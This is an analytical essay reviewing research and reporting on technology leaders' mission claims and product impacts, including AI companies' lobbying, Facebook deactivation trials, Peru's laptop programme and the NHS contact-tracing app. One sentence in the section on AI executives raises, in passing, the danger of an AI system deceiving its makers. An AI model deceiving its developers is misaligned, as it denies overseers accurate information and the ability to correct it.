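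Seventeen interviews can't show how often this happens, and the researchers didn't follow any products to see whether they changed. Outsiders would also find it hard to tell, because they see a company's published principles and its scandals but rarely hear about the products it decided not to launch or the harm its ethics team prevented. One interviewee hoped to start an industry-wide "race to the top" on ethics, a phrase Anthropic's leaders use about safety, but rivals have little to copy if companies keep their successes private.

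Other employees could demand more, but many own shares. O'Mara (2023) argues in *Can Firms Act Morally?* that stock awards long held back activism among office staff by giving them an interest in the company's profits. An engineer with $300,000 in company shares loses $30,000 if a reform lowers the price by 10 percent. She may also have to give up shares if she resigns in protest, as Coxon did when he left Anthropic. Warehouse workers and contractors usually have no shares to lose, and some have tried to form unions, but O'Mara notes that the companies spend whatever it takes to resist unions.

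O'Mara also blames investors who want fast growth, and special shares that give founders control. Large majorities of Facebook's outside shareholders have voted for equal voting rights, but they have lost because Zuckerberg holds most of the votes. O'Mara acknowledges that a founder with that much control could use it to do the right thing at the investors' expense, but she thinks founders tend to see new products as their main gift to the world. In March 2022, four weeks into the war in Ukraine, Zuckerberg was promoting the metaverse, his planned virtual world, at a conference. She therefore expects reform to come from government, as long as the industry doesn't write the rules.

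### Whether the benefit depends on the exemption

Critics have to do more than show that a claim is self-serving. A vaccine manufacturer profits from saying that its vaccine saves lives, but the claim may well be true. A company can also gain too much from a true claim. Water companies can truthfully say that nobody can live without water, which is why governments usually control what they charge and test what they supply.

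One test is whether the public would lose the benefit if the company had to follow the rule it opposes. In 2016, Uber and Lyft spent more than $8 million on a referendum to replace a rule in Austin, Texas, that required fingerprint checks for ride-hailing drivers. They lost and left the city. Smaller services that accepted the checks, including a non-profit called RideAustin, replaced them, so residents still had ride-hailing under the rule, although some of the new apps failed on a busy night. A year later the Texas legislature overrode the city, and Uber and Lyft came back.

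An AI safety bill that Anthropic drafted in 2026 raises the same question. Gold (2026), in *Anthropic’s leaked AI bill sparks backlash*, reported that the leak put a company known for promoting safety on the defensive. Merchant (2026), in *We cannot under any circumstances let AI firms govern the future*, quoted Politico's summary of the bill, under which the government could block a model only if it posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of causing more than $1 billion in damage or killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people. California's SB 53 contains similar language. Merchant allowed that the bill's drafters might have genuine fears and want the government to be able to step in, but he considered the bill "a bad joke".

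The bill would also have overridden many state laws. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, thought this meant it was not clearly better than no bill, though he gave the company credit for taking stands that hurt it on other matters. Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling* (2026) reprints a reply by Anthony Cimino, who leads Anthropic's federal affairs team. Cimino said that policymakers had wanted to see the company's proposals in the form of a bill, and that the draft left out some things the company would like to become law. Mowshowitz accepted that nobody puts a whole wish list into a bill, but he took the draft as a sign of what Anthropic would settle for.

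A federal power to block dangerous models could protect people without cancelling stricter state laws, just as the federal minimum wage lets states set a higher one. Anthropic's warnings about catastrophe support that power much better than the bill's override of state laws. Companies have a fair complaint about having to follow many different sets of rules, and a defender of the bill could argue that Congress would never pass it without the override, but these arguments are about convenience and votes.

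Lansing (2026), in *Anthropic Wants To Set The Rules*, sees a pattern in Anthropic's opposition to California's SB 1047 in 2024 and its later endorsement of the much weaker SB 53. Lansing omits that, after legislators amended SB 1047, Anthropic told the governor the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Critics also risk faulting a company whatever it does, for claiming to be above the law if it opposes rules and for trying to write its own if it proposes them. If a company supported a rule that would cost it more than its rivals, that would be good evidence of sincerity. Anthropic's endorsement of SB 53 was weak evidence, because the bill largely required it to publish the kind of safety policy it had published since 2023.

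AI companies rely on political donations as well as their reputations. Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026) reports that AI companies, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to political groups before the November midterms. Stan's *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (2026) reports that some of these groups, backed by OpenAI and Andreessen's firm, set out to block state AI rules. A politician who gives way to a company because of its money may not care whether it is improving the world.

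### Holding companies to their words

Defenders of mission statements reply that when a company claims to do good, other people can hold it to that claim. First Things (2024) recounts that Schmidt first doubted Google's motto, "Don't be evil", because there was no book about evil except maybe the Bible. He came to like the lack of a definition because it let any employee object to a decision that seemed wrong. Nachtwey and Seidl agree that the motto restricted what Google could do. When leaders broke with it, as many employees thought they had over a Pentagon drone contract, staff could hold the company "hostage" to its public image.

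Dobrygowski (2026), in *Silicon Valley's Moral Posturing Is an AI Power Play*, argues that technology leaders now make more moral claims because the public no longer believes their promises of utopia. One of his examples is Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models, in which the Pentagon labelled the company a supply chain risk. Dobrygowski thinks the dispute was about who decides what is right when the military uses AI, and he doesn't want to leave such decisions to chief executives. But he welcomes the moral debate, because churches, campaigners and ordinary citizens have been thinking about technology and morality for much longer than the companies have.

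A company's promises are easier to enforce when they are specific. No court will decide whether Google has followed its motto "Don't be evil," and employees who think it hasn't can do little if the company can easily replace them. But in 2011 the Federal Trade Commission charged that Google had broken its own privacy promises when it used Gmail users' information to start a social network called Buzz. Google settled the case and accepted outside privacy audits for 20 years.

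## Whether technology leaders believe it and differ from other rich people

The Federal Trade Commission could act against Google over Buzz without deciding whether its founders had meant "Don't be evil". Sincerity matters more when predicting what a founder will do next. If Giridharadas is right about Zuckerberg, a founder who believes in his mission may fight a rule that a greedier one would accept. But very rich people seldom answer researchers' questions. When a team of social scientists approached the 100 richest people in technology, only one gave a face-to-face interview. Researchers have therefore relied mostly on what these people say in public.

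### Counting justifications

In a 2020 working paper and a 2023 journal article, Nachtwey and Seidl studied how often technology billionaires justify business by its power to solve social problems, and how often they appeal to something else, such as competition. They collected 90 interviews, speeches and similar documents from 2009 to 2018 by 30 people on the 2015 Forbes list of the 400 richest Americans. (The working paper's table lists 28.) All had made their money at fairly young technology companies, so the group includes Page, Zuckerberg and Musk but not Bill Gates. Nachtwey and Seidl compared the 2,326 paragraphs in these documents with about 1.5 million from *Wired* and about 161,000 from *Harvard Business Review*, a magazine for managers.

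Coders read 1,518 paragraphs from the three collections and sorted them by type of justification. For example, an argument for driverless cars based on road deaths counted as solutionist, while a claim that friendship was no excuse for failing to make a profit counted as a market justification. Other types included efficiency, creativity, the public good and sustainability. Paragraphs with no clear justification went into a residual group.

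The coders chose the same label 77 percent of the time. Their Krippendorff's alpha was 0.70, where 0 means chance agreement and 1 means perfect agreement. The score rises to 0.87 if we exclude cases in which one coder saw a justification and the other chose the residual group, but this overstates their agreement, because deciding whether a paragraph makes a moral claim at all is a large part of the coders' task.

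Nachtwey and Seidl then used software to estimate the mix of justifications in the paragraphs nobody had read. The program learned which words tend to go with each justification, then worked out which mix would best account for the words in the whole collection. This avoids labeling each paragraph and counting the labels, a method in which small errors can badly distort the result. Suppose that 100 of 1,000 paragraphs are solutionist, and that a program labels nine out of ten correctly. It finds 90 of the 100 but also mislabels 90 of the other 900 as solutionist, so it counts 180, almost twice the true number.

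Among the billionaires, solutionism came first, closely followed by faith in markets and in efficiency. Nachtwey and Seidl warn against reading much into small differences, so the order of these three is uncertain. When tested on paragraphs that people had already labelled, the program was roughly accurate but undercounted the residual group. Nachtwey and Seidl had also looked for documents in which the billionaires described their motives or beliefs, so the result shows how they talk about their purpose. They would probably sound different on an earnings call with investors.

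Solutionism was somewhat less prominent in *Wired*. It became more common after the dot-com crash and the financial crisis, and its rise slowed during the techlash. Appeals to the public good followed almost the opposite course. They were common in the 1990s, when governments first argued over internet regulation, faded in the 2000s and later returned. *Harvard Business Review* contained very little solutionism. *Improving the world à la Silicon Valley* (Lorenz-Meyer, 2023) reported the same pattern from the journal article.

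Nachtwey and Seidl also argue that most of these leaders believe what they say. Their evidence for this is interviews, insiders' accounts and anecdotes, not the counting. Astro Teller, who ran Google's laboratory for experimental projects, once met the producers of *Silicon Valley*, a television comedy about the industry. He left in a huff after telling them that his laboratory did things that would change the world. Nachtwey and Seidl don't think an insincere person would react like that. But people also lose their tempers when someone makes fun of their work, even if they don't believe in it.

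Nachtwey believes that technology leaders are sincere, but SciTechDaily quotes him as saying that people should regard the technology giants' self-portrayals "with a great deal of skepticism". The two views are compatible because leaders can sincerely believe claims that are wrong.

### Compared with whom?

Brockmann, Drews and Torpey (2021), who got only one interview, also turned to text. *A class for itself?* started from Forbes's 2017 list of the 100 richest people in technology. Half were American and 94 were men. Thirty had verified English-language accounts on Twitter, now X, and the researchers collected 49,790 of their tweets and the same number from a random sample of American users. They also gathered mission statements from 60 of the group's charitable foundations and the letters that 17 of the 100 wrote when they joined the Giving Pledge.

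Brockmann and colleagues found that technology billionaires often promised to make the world a better place, but no more than other extremely wealthy people did. This appears to contradict Nachtwey and Seidl, who treat such talk as the defining feature of technology's elite. But Nachtwey and Seidl compared what technology billionaires said with articles in two magazines, while Brockmann and colleagues compared the billionaires' pledge letters with letters by other signers. An oil billionaire might write about supply chains in *Harvard Business Review* and about future generations in his pledge letter, so he would resemble Zuckerberg only in the study of pledge letters.

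Neither comparison is ideal. People who write for *Harvard Business Review* are usually explaining how to manage something, so they have less reason to mention world hunger. The pledge letters have the opposite problem, because anyone announcing a gift of half his fortune has reason to say that he cares about the world. They also exclude the many rich people who never signed, so they can't be used to compare technology billionaires with that group. A better study would apply Nachtwey and Seidl's categories to the same kind of document, such as career interviews, from billionaires in technology, retail, oil and finance.

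Even the pledge letters differed in some ways. Technology signers used more positive words for the length of their letters than other signers did, and about half as many religious words. In their discussion, Brockmann and colleagues say that technology signers had a more expansive and positive vision of philanthropy, which is hard to reconcile with their summary. Perhaps both groups promised a better world, and the technologists described it more cheerfully.

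The most common word in the foundations' mission statements was "research" for the oldest group, who had made their money mainly in hardware, "school" for the software generation, and "can" for the youngest, who had made theirs on the internet. Neither "state" nor "government" was among the 50 most common words, although governments pay for much of the world's education and research. This fits the charge that solutionists overlook politics, but a foundation's website mostly describes the foundation's own work.

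The findings on merit and democracy are weaker. Brockmann and colleagues counted words from lists, without regard to context. The billionaires used words related to merit in 4,633 tweets and the random users in 2,267. The researchers took this as a sign that the billionaires see the world as one where ability is rewarded. But the list of merit words included "great", one of the two words the billionaires used most, so a tweet in which a founder called his new phone great would count as talk about merit. A second list, of words about achievement, gave a similar result (19,431 uses against 9,439), but chief executives in any industry might talk about achievement more than ordinary people do.

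The billionaires also mentioned democracy more often, in 2.7 percent of tweets compared with 1.4 percent. The list of words counted as mentions of democracy included "popular" and any word beginning with "conferenc", so an invitation to a software conference counted.

Brockmann and colleagues then checked which subjects appeared together. Words about money and words about democracy had a correlation of 0.05 among ordinary users and 0.01 among the billionaires, where 0 means no connection and 1 a perfect one. The researchers concluded that the billionaires deny a link between money and democracy, and that this is illogical because their tweets linked both subjects to power. But people can tweet about money and democracy separately without denying a connection between them. Some tweets can mention power and money, and others power and democracy, without any contradiction. The researchers acknowledge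 that they don't know whether the pattern reflects belief or strategy.

The researchers' claim that technology's elite forms a distinct class also rests partly on software that could tell the billionaires' tweets from other people's about 80 percent of the time. The billionaires' tweets were full of company names like Airbnb, Tesla and Salesforce, which made them easier to identify, so the result is weaker evidence of a distinct class than it seems. The subjects the researchers expected to set the group apart, including merit, democracy, power and money, explained only about 5 percent of the difference.

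### What founders told a survey

A survey avoids comparing different kinds of text, because everyone answers the same questions. For *Predispositions and the Political Behavior of American Economic Elites*, Broockman, Ferenstein and Malhotra (2018) wrote to 4,245 founders and chief executives of technology companies in February 2017. They received 691 replies and dropped 88 from people who were neither American citizens nor residents. Most of the remaining 603 respondents were millionaires. They also asked 1,152 political donors and 1,636 members of the public the same questions.

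The founders held an unusual mix of political views. Seventy-six percent supported higher taxes on people earning over $250,000 a year, and 82 percent supported universal health care even if it meant raising taxes. But 82 percent also wanted the government to make it easier to fire workers, and 74 percent wanted labour unions to lose influence. When people had to choose among four combinations of policies, the founders were the only group in which a majority wanted light regulation with taxes on the wealthy to pay for social programmes.

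| Preferred policy | Technology founders | Democratic donors | Republican donors | Millionaires among the public |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regulate tightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 18% | 63% | 3% | 32% |
| Regulate lightly, tax the wealthy for social programmes | 60% | 35% | 21% | 30% |
| Regulate tightly, no such taxes | 3% | 1% | 2% | 9% |
| Regulate lightly, no such taxes | 19% | 2% | 75% | 29% |

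The last column is based on only about 70 people, but the donor samples are large and most of the donors were also millionaires. On these questions, then, technology founders did differ from other rich people. Gelfand (2020) interviewed two of the researchers for *The Rise of the 'Liberaltarian'*, whose title comes from a nickname for this mix of liberal and libertarian views.

Broockman and colleagues tested whether the founders oppose regulation because it would cost them money. They asked half of each group whether it was fair for Uber to raise fares when demand is high, and the other half whether it was fair for florists to raise prices on a holiday. Among the founders, 93 percent thought Uber's increases were fair and 96 percent thought the florists' were. Most of the public, in both parties, thought the florists' increases were unfair. The founders had nothing to gain from higher flower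 prices, so they were apparently applying a principle.

Computer science students at Stanford, who were not yet rich, gave similar answers. Fifty-seven percent of them chose light regulation with taxes on the wealthy, compared with 39 percent of biology students there. The researchers acknowledge that the computer science students may have been thinking of their future careers. But concern for their future wealth would also have given them a reason to oppose the taxes.

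This is better evidence of sincerity than a speech, but it concerns the founders' belief in markets, not whether they believe their own companies improve the world. Most of these founders also wanted the federal government to spend more on the poor, which complicates Nachtwey and Seidl's account, in which solutionists treat poverty as a technical failure instead of a result of unequal wealth and power. But they doubted that the government runs social programmes well, and they viewed privately run ones more favourably than Democrats did.

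The survey covered founders with ordinary levels of success, so it may not describe the few dozen billionaires whose companies have the most power. Founders who agreed to a higher tax in the questionnaire also didn't have to pay it. The answers are almost ten years old. In 2017 only 9 percent of the founders said they had supported Donald Trump, whereas Musk and Andreessen both endorsed him in 2024.

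### The people who write the software

If solutionism motivates employees as well as leaders, employees should express it too. Thaa, Ivanova and colleagues, including Nachtwey, interviewed 17 software workers in Germany and Switzerland in 2020 and 2021 for *Building the Future?*, a study in the journal *tripleC*. They found that the workers strongly wanted to do useful work but had little faith that technology is good in itself or that disruption improves society.

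Some of the workers believed in their company's mission. Others found the idea pretentious, and one said that work was not where she could "combat world hunger". Several compared software to a hammer or a plough, which people can use well or badly. One thought he contributed to society partly by making sure that technology "doesn't have to be employed everywhere".

Many of the workers thought commercial pressures made their work less useful. They complained that deadlines were too short for good work and that rival firms built incompatible programs for the same job. One regretted that his product was not really needed because competitors already sold tools that did the job. Diamandis, by contrast, believes that the biggest problems are the biggest business opportunities. Yet some of the same workers spoke of technology as a force nobody could stop. One compared criticising it to criticising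 the sun for coming up, which would not change anything.

These 17 people mostly made software for other businesses, and none of this is evidence of what engineers in California think. Thaa and colleagues suggest that workers at digital platforms might think differently, and Nachtwey and Seidl met many believers at Google.

### AI executives since 2017

The leaders of AI companies write long essays about society, which give researchers more to work with than tweets do. In *Tracing the Techno-Supremacy Doctrine*, Pérez-Urbina (2025) examined 14 texts published between 2017 and 2025, two by each of seven executives and investors. The doctrine is an excessive trust in technology as the best answer to complicated social problems, which is close to solutionism. He marked sentences that expressed or reinforced this trust and sentences that went against it. He gave double weight to the ideas he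 considered central, adjusted for length and subtracted the total against the doctrine from the total for it.

The scores varied widely. Both of Andreessen's texts were among the most one-sided in favour of technology, while a 2023 speech by Amodei about Anthropic's safety policy was at the other end of the range. Ten of the 14 texts combined a vision of an almost perfect future with the idea that technology is the main or inevitable cause of progress. Andreessen's manifesto acknowledged no risks. The other 13 texts did, but each answered them in a way that favoured technology, for example by proposing a technical remedy.

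Pérez-Urbina finds this pattern insidious because it leads readers to expect a technical answer to every harm. That worry is fair for unemployment or inequality, but less convincing when the danger is an AI system deceiving its makers, since engineers will have to do much of the work of preventing that.

Five of the seven authors became more favourable to technology from their earlier text to their later one. The most favourable and most unfavourable scores both came after ChatGPT launched in late 2022. Sundar Pichai argued in 2020 that Google wanted regulation of AI. In 2025 he wrote that good policy should address risks "without stymying innovation". Vinod Khosla, an investor in OpenAI, also moved from a balanced position to a strongly favourable one. Only Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, clearly became less favourable.

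Two texts per person are too few to show a change of mind. Amodei's score rose between 2023 and 2024, but the earlier text was about a safety policy and the later one, *Machines of Loving Grace*, was about AI's benefits. His 2026 essay on AI's dangers was published too late to be included. Pérez-Urbina cautions that the scores don't measure anyone's beliefs and that authors adapt to their audience. He thinks Suleyman and Amodei sometimes express a milder optimism that leaves room for laws and institutions, but he wonders whether this too could help keep the industry in charge of its own oversight.

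### What private evidence could add

One weakness of all this public text is that the leaders may not have written it. Brockmann and colleagues admit that public relations staff may run the billionaires' Twitter accounts, but reply that such staff presumably express their clients' views. They add that rich people outside technology can afford the same help and still tweet differently. This is evidence that the two groups present themselves differently, but it doesn't show what either group believes.

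Leaders may also say similar things because the occasion calls for them. *The Compulsory Imaginary* (2026) compared essays by the chief executives of two rival AI companies and found different styles but the same rhetorical structure. It argues that imitation is unlikely to be the whole explanation, since competitors have good reason to sound different, but allows that imitation and shared market pressures may contribute. If two people with different temperaments and ideas about risk make the same kind of argument, its form is a poor guide to what either of them thinks.

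Lawsuits can produce evidence that nobody prepared for the public. In May 2026 a court heard Musk's case against OpenAI, which accused the company of betraying its non-profit origins. *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) reports testimony by Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer. She said Altman had told her that OpenAI's lawyers had cleared a new model to skip review by an internal safety board, and she answered "no" when asked whether she believed he was telling the truth.

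If Murati's account is right, Altman misled a colleague about a safety procedure, which counting words in his essays could not have revealed. That would not prove he is cynical about OpenAI's mission, because a person can mislead others for a cause he believes in. Murati now runs a competing AI company, and each side in a trial looks for evidence that helps it. Musk lost the case, as Tabios (2026) reports in *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*.

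Leaders write internal messages for an audience too, so these may not show what they believe. In 2016 Andrew Bosworth, a Facebook vice-president, told staff in a memo that connecting people was good even if someone died in a terrorist attack planned with the company's tools. He appeared to believe in the mission to an alarming degree. When BuzzFeed published the memo in 2018, he said he had not agreed with it even when he wrote it and had wanted to start a debate. Zuckerberg said he had strongly disagreed with it.

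An email that Zuckerberg sent to colleagues in November 2012, nine months after his letter to investors, is more revealing because he was making a business decision. A British parliamentary committee published it in 2018 from the papers of a lawsuit by an app developer. Zuckerberg was considering the terms on which other companies could build apps that used Facebook's data. He wrote that helping people share things through those apps "may be good for the world but it's not good for us" unless people also shared them on Facebook. Even in private, he considered what was good for the world, but he did not assume it would also be good for Facebook.

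## Whether the products bring the promised improvement

Zuckerberg could believe his letter to investors and still be wrong about what Facebook does for people. To find out what a product does, researchers compare people who have it with similar people who don't. The most reliable method is a randomised trial, in which a lottery decides who gets the product, so that the groups differ only by chance at the start. Researchers have tested few of the industry's promises this way. An early exception was a plan to give a laptop to every child in the world.

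### Laptops in rural Peru

Nicholas Negroponte, founding chairman of the Media Lab at MIT, described One Laptop per Child in a 2005 lecture at the Carnegie Council. He said the solution to any big problem, such as poverty or the environment, includes education. He hoped to produce as many as 200 million laptops in the second year, at about $100 each. He wanted teachers on his side but called them "not, in the end, the major agents of change", because he thought the children did most of the work. Internet News' *Negroponte's $100 Notebook* (2006) quotes him as saying "the motivation is to eliminate poverty".

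One Laptop per Child had Google and the chipmaker AMD as partners, but it was a non-profit, so its managers had no shareholders to satisfy. Negroponte also sat on the board of Motorola, where his duty was to get shareholders as much as possible of any saving on a phone's display, while in his own project the saving would go to the children. The project's results are therefore a fairly clean test of faith in the technology.

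Peru distributed 902,000 of the laptops, more than any other country. They cost governments closer to $200 each, so Peru's cost about $180 million in total. That would have paid for a year of primary school for about 410,000 children at the country's per-pupil spending at the time.

*Technology and Child Development* (Cristia, Ibarrarán and colleagues, 2012) studied 319 small schools in poor rural districts. In 2009, 209 schools chosen by lottery received laptops for every pupil and teacher, and the other 110 served as a comparison group. About 15 months later, 82 percent of pupils in the laptop schools had used a computer at school in the previous week, against 26 percent in the other schools. But average maths and language scores were only 0.003 standard deviations higher in the laptop schools. An effect of 0.2 is usually considered small, so this difference is practically zero, although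 the margin of error allows for a true gain or loss of up to about 0.11.

The pupils with laptops did somewhat better on tests of reasoning, verbal fluency and processing speed. The gains equaled about five months of normal development but could have been due to chance. In the journal version of the study, Cristia, Ibarraran and colleagues (2017) called this evidence inconclusive.

Schools may need more than 15 months to learn how to use computers. *The Effects of the One Laptop per Child Program in Peru* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2026) summarises a study of 531 other schools from the same lottery, with data up to 2019. The study found no effect on test scores, on finishing school or on going to university. It ruled out an average gain of more than 0.05 in second-grade scores, whereas systematic phonics raises reading scores by about 0.4. The cognitive gains did not appear in these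 schools either, and the share of pupils who moved up a grade each year fell by one percentage point. A draft, *Laptops in the Long-Run* (Cueto, Beuermann and colleagues, 2024), also reported that fewer pupils finished school on time, but it warned that this result might not hold up, and the final version softened it.

The laptops seem to have failed mainly because teaching hardly changed. Teachers in the laptop schools were more likely to receive training, but they were no better with computers afterwards and used them in class only a little more. In the first trial, the laptops came with few programs tied to the maths and language lessons, and nobody told teachers clearly which activities to use for what. Sarewitz and Nelson's rules would predict this failure, since a laptop doesn't by itself teach a child to read. Each laptop also held about 200 books, in villages where most families owned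 five or fewer, but the children's reading habits did not change.

Negroponte had also had a warning that families might be afraid to use the laptops. In his 2005 lecture, he recalled giving laptops to Cambodian schoolchildren, who took them home but left them shut because their parents were afraid of having to pay for any damage. His son told the children that they couldn't break them, and the families changed their minds. In Peru, some parents and head teachers had the same fear, and only about 40 percent of the pupils had taken a laptop home in the week before the survey.

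The Peruvian results don't prove that computers are useless in schools. Hardly any of the schools in the first trial had internet access, and a separate study of Peruvian schools that did get access found gains of 0.06 to 0.11 after five years. Programmes elsewhere that combined software with extra after-school lessons have also worked. But the promise was that the laptop would be enough on its own. The organisation's chief executive still called the project an "outstanding success" in Xconomy's *One Laptop Per Child CEO*, partly because it had demonstrated a theory of learning by doing on a large scale.

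### Free Basics in India

Facebook's Free Basics app, originally called Internet.org, let mobile phone customers in poor countries use Facebook and a selection of simple websites without paying for data. Facebook set the technical rules for the websites, and local phone companies carried the traffic. In a December 2015 article for *The Times of India*, Zuckerberg compared the service to public libraries and hospitals. He wrote that for every ten people who get online, roughly one escapes poverty, and that half of the people who first went online through Free Basics were paying for the full internet within 30 days.

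Facebook published no randomised trial showing that Free Basics brings people online. Without one, the share of users who pay for data within 30 days is weak evidence, because people who are about to buy a data plan are the most likely to try a free app. Suppose 100 people sign up and 50 of them are paying for data a month later. If 45 of those 50 would have bought data that month anyway, Free Basics brought five people online.

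Indian campaigners objected mainly to Facebook's role as gatekeeper. A new Indian social network would have to persuade poor customers to pay for data when Facebook cost them nothing. Facebook urged its users to write to the telecoms regulator, which received huge numbers of nearly identical messages. The regulator complained that Facebook was turning the consultation into a "crudely majoritarian and orchestrated opinion poll". In February 2016 it banned phone companies from charging different prices for data depending on the content. It reasoned that most Indians were not yet online, and that such pricing would let phone companies shape their experience of the internet. Andreessen, then on Facebook's board, tweeted that anti-colonialism had been economically catastrophic for India, and soon apologised.

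The regulator decided who should control access and didn't measure whether Free Basics helped anyone, so its ruling is no evidence that the service was useless. Later events weakened the case for it, though. That September the Indian company Jio launched a mobile network with several months of free data for the whole internet. Within a few years, the price of mobile data in India had fallen by more than 90 percent. Poor Indians had not faced a lasting choice between Facebook's selection and nothing. (In 2020 Facebook paid $5.7 billion for a stake in Jio's parent company.)

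India was lucky to have an investor willing to lose so much money, and a ban might have hurt people more in a country without one. Free Basics continued elsewhere. In 2022, *The Wall Street Journal* reported, based on internal documents, that faults in Facebook's software had let paid content such as videos into the free service. Facebook estimated that users were paying phone companies millions of dollars a month for data they thought was free.

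### What people would accept to give up Facebook

More than two billion people use Facebook by choice, which looks like good evidence that it benefits them. To estimate the benefit in money, Brynjolfsson, Collis and Eggers (2019), in *Using massive online choice experiments to measure changes in well-being*, offered people varying amounts to give up Facebook for a month. Some participants did give it up and receive the money, which gave them all a reason to answer honestly. The median user wanted about $48.

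*How much is social media worth?* (Corrigan, Alhabash and colleagues, 2018) reports auctions in which people bid to deactivate their Facebook accounts. The average user wanted more than $1,000 to do so for a year. In 2017 Facebook earned about $7 a month, or roughly $84 a year, in revenue for each American and Canadian user. If these valuations are right, users keep most of the value, which is consistent with Nordhaus's estimate that innovators capture only a small share of the value of their innovations.

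The same method gives even larger figures for other products. According to MIT Sloan, the median person would want $17,530 to go without search engines for a year, $8,414 to go without email and $3,648 to go without digital maps. These answers were hypothetical, and they measure what people would accept to give up a product, which can be far more than they could pay to keep it. The figures are still good evidence that people find these products very useful.

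A good way to check the Facebook figure is to study people who give up the site. In an experiment published in 2020, the economist Hunt Allcott and three colleagues paid a randomly chosen group of users to deactivate Facebook for four weeks before the 2018 American midterm elections. The median user wanted about $100 to do this, twice the figure from the choice experiment, so these valuations depend a lot on the sample and the method. Those who quit gained about an hour a day and spent some of it with friends and family. They knew less about the news, but their political views became less polarised. They also reported being slightly happier, by 0.09 standard deviations. After the experiment, they used Facebook about a fifth less than the comparison group.

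Later work suggests the effect on mood is even smaller. *The Effect of Deactivating Facebook and Instagram on Users' Emotional State* (Allcott, Gentzkow and colleagues, 2025) reports two much larger trials, run before the 2020 election by a team that included Meta employees. People who left Facebook for six weeks improved by 0.060 standard deviations compared with people who left for one week, and those who left Instagram improved by 0.041. A gain of 0.06 would move a typical person from the 50th percentile of happiness to about the 52nd. PsyPost's *Taking a break from social media does not improve mental health* reports a review that pooled past experiments and found no significant effect on good moods, bad moods or satisfaction with life.

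Even so, if Facebook is worth $48 or $100 a month to its users, they should feel worse without it, but on average they feel the same or slightly better.

### Products that people use and wish away

*When Product Markets Become Collective Traps* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2024) points out that when people say how much they would need to be paid to quit an app, they compare using it with being the only person who doesn't, not with a world in which nobody has it.

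Suppose that all 1,000 students at a college use an app to arrange parties and compare themselves with one another. Maya is one of them. We can set her well-being in a world without the app at $0. With everyone on the app, she is at −$10 a month, because she hears about the parties but feels worse about herself. If she alone quits, she misses the parties too and falls to −$50. There are then two ways to work out what the app is worth to her:

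- Compared with quitting alone: −$10 − (−$50) = $40
- Compared with a world without the app: −$10 − $0 = −$10

Maya would refuse $30 to delete the app, but she would pay up to $10 to make it disappear for everyone. If the other students are like her, the app makes them $10,000 a month worse off, though an economist who adds up what they would accept to quit will conclude that it benefits them by $40,000 a month. Bursztyn and colleagues call this a product market trap. No student can escape it alone, and their continued use of the app doesn't show that they are glad it exists.

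To test this, in 2023 the researchers asked American college students who used TikTok or Instagram to choose between keeping their account and deactivating it for four weeks for payment. A computer drew the actual offer at random, so students had nothing to gain by exaggerating. The students then considered a plan under which all participants at their university would deactivate, but only if two thirds of the students there signed up.

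| Average among active users, for four weeks | TikTok | Instagram |
|---|---|---|
| Payment they wanted to quit alone | $55 | $47 |
| Payment they wanted if the other participants were also asked to quit | $39 | $37 |
| What they would pay for everyone to quit, themselves included | $24 | $6 |
| Share who would pay something for everyone to quit | 60% | 46% |

The TikTok figures imply that being the only person without the app is $79 a month worse than nobody having it ($55 + $24). *Product market traps in social media* (Bursztyn, Handel and colleagues, 2026) reports that the average payment to remove TikTok rises to $43 when students who don't use it are included. Users who wished the apps didn't exist most often said they still used them for fear of missing out.

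The researchers repeated the experiment with map apps to test whether students had given these answers because they disliked technology companies in general. People valued the apps less when everyone would lose them together, but the value stayed large and positive.

The results may not apply to everyone. Only 57 percent of the TikTok users and 46 percent of the Instagram users agreed to take part, and those who refused probably liked the apps more. Of the Instagram users who refused, 39 percent said they would prefer a world without Instagram, compared with 57 percent of those who agreed. Most participants were women of about 21, and a grandmother who uses Facebook to see family pictures may not be in a trap. The students also thought the mass deactivation was less than 50 percent likely to happen, but those who thought it more likely were more eager to be rid of the apps.

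The trap explains how people can demand money to leave a product that makes them worse off, but it doesn't fully explain the deactivation trials, in which people left while their friends stayed. Maya's well-being would have dropped from −$10 to −$50 in such a trial, but the real participants felt no worse. They may have overestimated how much they would miss, or used Facebook partly out of habit. They may also have lost things that questions about mood don't measure, such as news or a place to sell a sofa. Bursztyn and colleagues acknowledge that the fear of missing out may itself be mistaken.

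Felton (2026) also points out that in most trials one person quits social media while her friends carry on, whereas critics mostly worry about the effects of a whole generation of American teenagers taking it up. The trials could therefore find almost nothing even if the critics are right. A study published in 2022 got closer to the critics' question by using Facebook's staggered arrival at American colleges between 2004 and 2006. Students' mental health worsened by about 0.085 standard deviations after it arrived. That effect is still small, but it dates from before an algorithm ranked the news feed and before people had Facebook on their phones. Most of the research also comes from rich Western countries. *Testing the causal impact of social media usage around the globe* (Rathje, Ašimović and colleagues, 2025) describes a planned trial that would cover many other countries.

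Zuckerberg promised in 2012 that people who shared more would understand one another better. In the 2018 trial, the most direct test of that promise cited here, people who left Facebook became less polarised.

### The contact-tracing app

The NHS COVID-19 app for England and Wales did much better. When a user tested positive and agreed to share the result, the app alerted other users whose phones had recently been close by and told them to isolate. The British government had first tried to build its own system, which failed to detect most iPhones in a trial on the Isle of Wight. It then switched to software that Apple and Google developed together and gave to health authorities for free.

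Nobody ran a randomised trial, so *The epidemiological impact of the NHS COVID-19 App* (Wymant et al., 2021) estimated the app's effect in two other ways. Between late September and the end of December 2020, about 16.5 million people used the app regularly, and it sent about 1.7 million exposure alerts. About 6 percent of the people who received one later developed symptoms and tested positive, a rate similar to that for contacts traced by hand. The app had therefore warned roughly 100,000 people who were about to become ill. If enough of them stayed at home, they prevented further infections. One of the two methods, a model of this process, produced an estimate of 284,000 cases prevented.

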